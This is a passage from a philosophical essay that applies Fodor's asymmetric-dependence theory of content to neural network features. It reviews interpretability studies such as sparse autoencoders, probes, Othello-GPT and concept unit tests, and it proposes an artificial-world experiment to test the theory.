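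A crosscoder could also be used on retrained models, but to compare triggers, a researcher would have to examine each model's contribution to a shared feature separately. The feature has a single level of activity for each text, computed by summing the contributions of all the models. It can therefore be active on a fox passage because of the original model's activations, even if nothing in the retrained model responds to foxes. The crosscoder's training also favors shared features, so a shared feature is evidence of a useful correspondence but doesn't prove that two models have the same symbol.

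General similarity between models helps less. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss a common measure of whether two models treat the same inputs as similar. Large models often score well on it. Landau and Keren use Fodor's disjunction problem to object that two models can organise their inputs alike, yet this doesn't settle what any particular state represents. If dogs and foxes lie close together in both models, "dog" and "dog or fox" fit the similarity equally well. They also report Gröger and colleagues' finding that chance similarities grow with model size, and that many of the reported matches disappeared after a correction for this.

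### Brief further training

Instead of starting again, a researcher could train the finished model a little more, until dogs or foxes no longer activate the feature. The feature stays in the same place, which leaves much less doubt about which feature to examine. The result also depends on how the network is organised now. Some of Chen and colleagues' runs continued from saved checkpoints, but those models were still forming the heads in question, so the runs tested how models acquire them.

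A unit with two cues shows how the test would work. Let *a* be 1 for a doglike appearance and *b* be 1 for barking. Passages about dogs have both cues, and passages about foxes only the first. The feature is

*F* = ReLU(*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* − 0.5), with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1.

Further training reduces *F*² on passages about one of the animals. Each small step changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on *F*, and training stops when *F* reaches 0.

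| Further training | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *F* for dogs | *F* for foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Until foxes no longer activate *F* | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Until dogs no longer activate *F* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Silencing *F* for foxes leaves the dog link intact, but silencing it for dogs breaks both links, so the fox link depends asymmetrically on the dog link. The same procedure broke each link, so nobody had to choose where to break it. In the case where the cow and the horse shared a single cue, this procedure would break both links whichever animal the researcher chose, so the dependence would be mutual.

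The outcome also depends on the scale on which the network encodes its cues. Suppose that barking gives *b* the value 10 instead of 1, and that *w*₂ is 0.1 instead of 1. *F* responds to every passage exactly as before. But a given change in *w*₂ now has ten times as much effect on *F*, so training on dogs changes *w*₂ much more than *w*₁. When dogs stop activating *F*, *w*₁ is still about 0.985, and foxes activate *F* at about 0.485. The two links now look independent, but it is hard to believe that rescaling *b* and *w*₂ changed what the feature meant.

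One could fix the scale by convention, for example by giving every cue the same average size before training, but the choice would need some support from cases whose contents are not in dispute. Aydede's objection also applies here, because a network that has learned to ignore dogs no longer has its original dispositions. A defender can answer that breaking any link changes some disposition, and that brief retraining still shows how the network is currently organised as long as it adds no new routes. That answer is reasonable for the two-cue unit, which has no room for new routes, but in a large model a researcher would have to check that retraining had not added any.

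Brief further training is therefore closer to a synchronic test than retraining from scratch is. But there is still more than one way to break a link, and the training method determines which one is used.

### Functions acquired in training

On the main rival account, training history partly fixes content. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

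Their most straightforward example is the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers, it preserves states that help the model be right about the world. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough to give states functions concerning the world in restricted domains, such as a board game, where a model that tracks the position predicts legal moves better. Millière and Buckner note that predicting text in general does not look like the kind of task that gives states such functions.

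On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, adding a camera or a robot body does not help by itself, because training must have selected the network's states for guiding successful action. But on Fodor's theory, a new sensor could change the dependences at once.

Landau and Keren favour a related theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which functions can come from learning and feedback as well as evolution. Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman would have no settled contents, but thinks it could acquire them by interacting with its surroundings. Landau and Keren add that a state's content depends on what later parts of the system do with it as well as on what produces it.

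Fodor's objection to Dretske that learning has no clear end has much less force for a model with fixed weights. Its training has a last step, and the developers can keep a record of every text used. They can then look up whether a fox ever appeared during training.

Retraining is more directly relevant to this account than to Fodor's, since it shows which data produced a feature. But data can help produce a feature without being what the feature is for. For example, XML files speed up the formation of induction heads, but this doesn't show that the heads represent XML. They copy repeated patterns, which are common in XML.

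A better test would determine when the feature's activity improved the model's predictions. At several checkpoints, a researcher could silence the feature on passages about dogs and on passages about foxes, and measure the change in prediction error. If silencing it made predictions worse for dogs and better for foxes, training favoured the response to dogs, and the responses to foxes would count as errors. If predictions became worse for both, the feature would have the function of responding to both. It could have that function even if foxes activated it only through a unit for dogs, in which case the responses to foxes might be errors on Fodor's theory but correct on the functional account.

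Fodor objects that natural selection cannot separate properties that always occur together, such as being a dog and looking like one in the rabbit's past. Millikan and Neander reply that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not, so only the danger from dogs explains why the rabbit's response to them survived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agar answers that this explanation supports a different content, something like *predator of such and such a kind*.

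When applied to text prediction, the reply by Millikan and Neander does not favour dogs over the word "dog" as what a feature represents. The training error is calculated only from the text, which contains the word but not the animal. If every passage about a dog contains the word "dog", a feature that responds to the word lowers the error exactly as much as one that responds to the animal.

Training for accuracy seems to do better, because true answers earn the reward. But if human raters decide which answers are accurate, and they make no mistakes during training, the true answers are exactly the ones the raters believe. Researchers could train a second model with raters who were misinformed about some of the questions, and see whether its features tracked the facts or the raters' beliefs. But that model would have a different history, so on this account its states could have different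 functions. In the original model's history, the raters' beliefs were always true, but it was those beliefs that produced the rewards. The reasoning that favours dogs over look-alikes in the rabbit's case would therefore favour *what the raters believe* over *what is true*.

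## Artificial settings where the causes are known

When a program writes the training texts, a researcher can know what caused each sentence. Nobody can list all the causes behind a corpus of human writing, so a researcher who deletes the texts about dogs has to guess what else was removed with them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, separate the world, the data, and the observation function that turns the world into data. The world and the observation function behind photographs of handwriting are far too complicated to write down, but a researcher who invents a world can write down both, including every causal step from a dog to a sentence.

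The researcher can also set how often two things occur together. This is better than searching a corpus for passages where they occur separately, because such passages may be unusual in other ways. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) makes the same distinction for formal languages. Selecting datasets with a given property also changes which languages they tend to come from, but building the property into the generating process does not.

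### Sentences with four labelled concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a probabilistic grammar to generate 382,884 English sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence had labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. The researchers could set how often any two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

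The experiment left the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged and used the sentences to train probes and sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. It therefore tests the tools for finding features and does not show how correlations in a language model's own training data affect it.

Probes tracked the labels much better than individual autoencoder features did, as expected, since probes learn from the labels. Probes and one type of autoencoder gave fairly steady results until the correlation between two concepts reached 0.5, and above that most methods got worse. Sparse shift autoencoders kept performing well until the correlation was perfect. Most features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and classifiers kept improving until they could use at least ten features. A researcher who tests one "science" feature for asymmetric dependence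 may therefore be testing only part of the vehicle that carries the concept.

Steering a feature, however, also affected concepts other than the intended one. Mueller and colleagues set a feature to five times its maximum and measured how far the model's final activations shifted towards each concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the combined effect on the others, so a score of 0.25 means the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. Average scores were between 0.25 and 0.33, apart from one of 0.62. Steering two features together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other even though each affected several concepts.

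These side effects can make path cutting misleading. An experimenter who breaks the dog route by changing a "dog" feature may also disturb the fox route, and the two links will then seem to depend on each other.

Experiments on artificial activations give further reason for caution about sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Three types of autoencoder accounted for 67–73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one setting. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that stronger correlations between the true signals improved reconstruction but made the autoencoders' features slightly worse at detecting those signals, as one would expect from feature hedging.

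### Features that do nothing

A feature can match a concept closely without affecting what the model does. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small language models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. More than 99% of each model's output was well formed. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and looked for features that matched the rules of each grammar.

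They found several such features. In the arithmetic language, an operator needs the right number of expressions after it, and one feature was active exactly when one more expression was due. In the English fragment, there was a feature for each part of speech.

Menon and colleagues tested whether the model used the arithmetic feature by holding it at zero, at its largest value and at the negative of that value. They gave the model unfinished sequences that needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and it supplied the correct number every time. Holding the adjective feature at different values also had no visible effect on the mix of words in the English output. The features correlated with the grammar but did not cause the output. The models may still have tracked the count in some other way, because the intervention did not change the other features.

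Menon and colleagues then added a term to the autoencoder's training objective so that moving the features a given fraction of the way from their values on one token to their values on another would move the model's output by the same fraction. In the English fragment, this produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as predicted, though large changes to the features made much of the output ungrammatical. The method worked only for parts of speech whose possible successors are the same in every context. It found no such features for brackets or arithmetic.

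Fodor's 1990 clauses concern a symbol's causes, not its effects, so a feature that has no effect on the rest of the network could satisfy them. Fodor did not think such a feature would be a concept, however, because he separately required, among other things, that concepts act as mental causes and effects.

### Fodor's theory of concepts as a set of tests

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned several of these requirements into checks on image classifiers. They took the requirements from Fodor (1998), who also held that concepts apply to things in the world, that people can share them, and that complex concepts get their contents from their parts.

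The images belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline, so a dax might be a horizontal row of smooth ovals. Lovering and Pavlick tested five networks, three pretrained on large image collections and two trained from scratch. They used simple classifiers to predict the class and its component properties from each network's final activations.

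| Test | What the network has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Name the class correctly when one relevant property changes and the rest of the image stays the same | About 98% correct |
| Token of a type | Represent a property such as *vertical* in the same way in classes that the classifier has not seen | Largely passed, with about 75% correct in the harder version |
| Modular | Keep the other properties when an experimenter removes one | Largely passed |
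| Causal | Stop using a property to name the class once an experimenter has removed it | All five networks failed |

In the causal test, the researchers removed information about layout until the classifier for layout no longer worked. The networks still told a dax from a slup far more often than chance, although the two differ only in layout. So whatever produced the name "dax" did not rely on the representation of *horizontal* that the researchers had found. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "dax" as a symbol of its own, alongside the symbols for its parts. That would be a problem for Fodor's account, which says that a whole gets its content from its parts.

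Lovering and Pavlick looked for the missing connection in earlier layers. The networks recognised whole classes only after they recognised the component properties, and the overall error rates roughly matched. A network that named a dax wrongly should also have been wrong about one of its parts, but until the last layer the two kinds of error fell on different images. Lovering and Pavlick treat this result as inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing would also disagree. The failure to find a connection may also be due to the erasure method, which removed a single linear direction. When they removed more directions, performance fell on every property.

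These experiments test Fodor's account of concepts, not asymmetric dependence. The researchers decided in advance that "dax" means a horizontal row of smooth ovals, which is the sort of fact the 1990 theory is supposed to explain. One of their variations resembled the disjunction problem. They gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training images, then tested the networks on images where colour and class no longer matched. The pretrained networks were correct about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. Colour had evidently become a second trigger for the names, but nobody checked whether its effect depended on that of shape.

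Pavlick and other colleagues later found better evidence of causal structure. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks on tasks that combined two rules, such as that one shape must be inside another and touching it. They could often find a part of the network that handled one rule and remove it while leaving the other rule largely intact. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied networks that judge whether two objects are the same. Replacing a network's internal information about an object's colour or shape changed the judgement as predicted, at least in the early layers.

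The 2024 result shows the kind of connection between parts and whole that the 2022 tests failed to find, though the task was different and the researchers had optimised the intervention to succeed. It also shows more than erasure, which, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), can show that a model uses a concept but not how. Neither follow-up tested whether one trigger of a concept depends on another.

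### Othello-GPT and the board behind the moves

The best-known artificial setting is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly played games, each written as a list of the squares where the players had moved. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

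A probe could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Li and colleagues then changed the activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves the model included and legal moves it missed. The predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered board. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the predictions from before the edit.

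*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model's internal board has a simpler form when each disc is described as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared board probes with summaries of the moves that ignore flipping, and concluded that the evidence for an internal board is strongest when discs are described relative to the player about to move. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites the edits as evidence that the model meets another of Fodor's conditions, his 1975 requirement that representations have causal powers.

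Othello is a poor setting for a test of asymmetric dependence because the moves determine the board. No experiment can change the board while keeping the list of moves the same, so the two are hard to separate as candidates for what a feature is about. Researchers can still check whether different lists of moves that lead to the same board have the same effect on the model. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports a result by Vafa and colleagues that a version of the model trained on championship games fails this check. It predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

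Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, removed the main obstacle by training a model on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost trapped discs. The two games have the same starting position and the same test for a legal move, so the same list of moves can fit both games but lead to different boards. When a list fitted both, of the total probability the model gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% was on moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering a small circuit in the middle layers could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%, but steering a comparable component outside the circuit had no effect.

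This is close to what a test of asymmetric dependence needs, because the researchers know both possible causes of the text and can control which one the model's predictions follow. But either game could have produced the list of moves, so the model is predicting correctly when it divides the probability between them, not mistaking one game for the other.

### A protocol for a small world

A suitable world needs two kinds of thing and a condition under which one is mistaken for the other. For example, a program could generate scenes that each contain a dog, a fox or a sheep, and write a short report of each scene that ends with the animal's name. A fox's tail isn't visible at dusk, so the report of a fox at dusk describes its outline as a dog's and ends with "dog".

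| Animal | Light | Outline | Habit | Name in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Day or dusk | Lean | Barks | "Dog" |
| Fox | Day | Bushy | Slinks | "Fox" |
| Fox | Dusk | Lean | Slinks | "Dog" |
| Sheep | Day or dusk | Woolly | Grazes | "Sheep" |

Each cue has many wordings, and the test reports use combinations that did not appear in training, so the network cannot succeed by memorising whole reports. A third of the dog reports leave out the outline and another third leave out the habit. With these omissions, the correlation between "lean" and "barks" is about 0.06 in a set of 1,200 reports, with 600 about dogs, 150 about foxes in each light and 300 about sheep. If every dog report included both cues, the correlation would be about 0.77, well above the level at which Mueller and colleagues' methods began to fail.

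A small language model learns to predict these reports. It can learn to write "dog" for foxes at dusk by using the lean outline, which also works for dogs, or by using the combination of "dusk" and "slinks", which never occurs with a dog. The data therefore don't determine whether the fox link will depend on the dog link.

A second world, the control, has the same scenes, but every fox appears in the reports as "dog", by day as well as at dusk. A feature for the word "dog" should then be about both animals, so a sound procedure should not find a one-way dependence.

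The researchers fix the following steps before training any network.

1. Choose the feature *F* that is most active just before the word "dog" in reports about dogs, without looking at any report about foxes. Set the level of activity that counts as a tokening.
2. Collect the reports about each animal that activate *F*. Find the 16 connections into *F* that contribute most on those reports, and check that blocking all of them silences *F*.
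3. Block every combination of the 16 connections, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, by giving each blocked connection the signal it would carry for a report about a sheep.
4. Count an animal's link as broken if fewer than 5% of its reports still activate *F*.
5. Repeat the procedure on 20 networks in each world, each with different random starting weights.

The researchers make every cut inside the network and apply the same rule to both links. They do not change the world, for example by altering how dogs look or removing dusk, because mixing changes to the world with changes to the network made it possible to assign any content to the unit in the cow and horse example.

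A network counts in favour of asymmetric dependence if some combination of cuts breaks the fox link alone and no combination breaks the dog link alone. Any other result counts against it. The researchers also need a threshold for the whole experiment, such as at least 15 favourable networks out of 20 in the first world and no more than 5 in the second. If the one-way pattern is common in the second world too, the procedure is faulty and the result from the first world is not evidence for asymmetric dependence.

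A positive result would show that training on text can produce a one-way dependence and that an experiment can detect it. Even in the small world, it would not prove that *F* is about dogs and not about the words, such as "lean" and "barks", through which dogs affect the network. Whether the program makes a mistake at dusk also depends on how the designer describes it. Someone else could say that the program correctly uses "dog" for dogs and for foxes at dusk, and the reports would be the same.

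Much more would remain unproved about models trained on human text. Their features have far too many incoming routes to carry out the third step, and researchers would have to find the right feature with tools that often fail even when the answer is known. In the artificial setting, the program reports every animal it generates, so the link from dogs to text is a law by design. No experiment on a network would show that human writing is regular enough to provide such a law.
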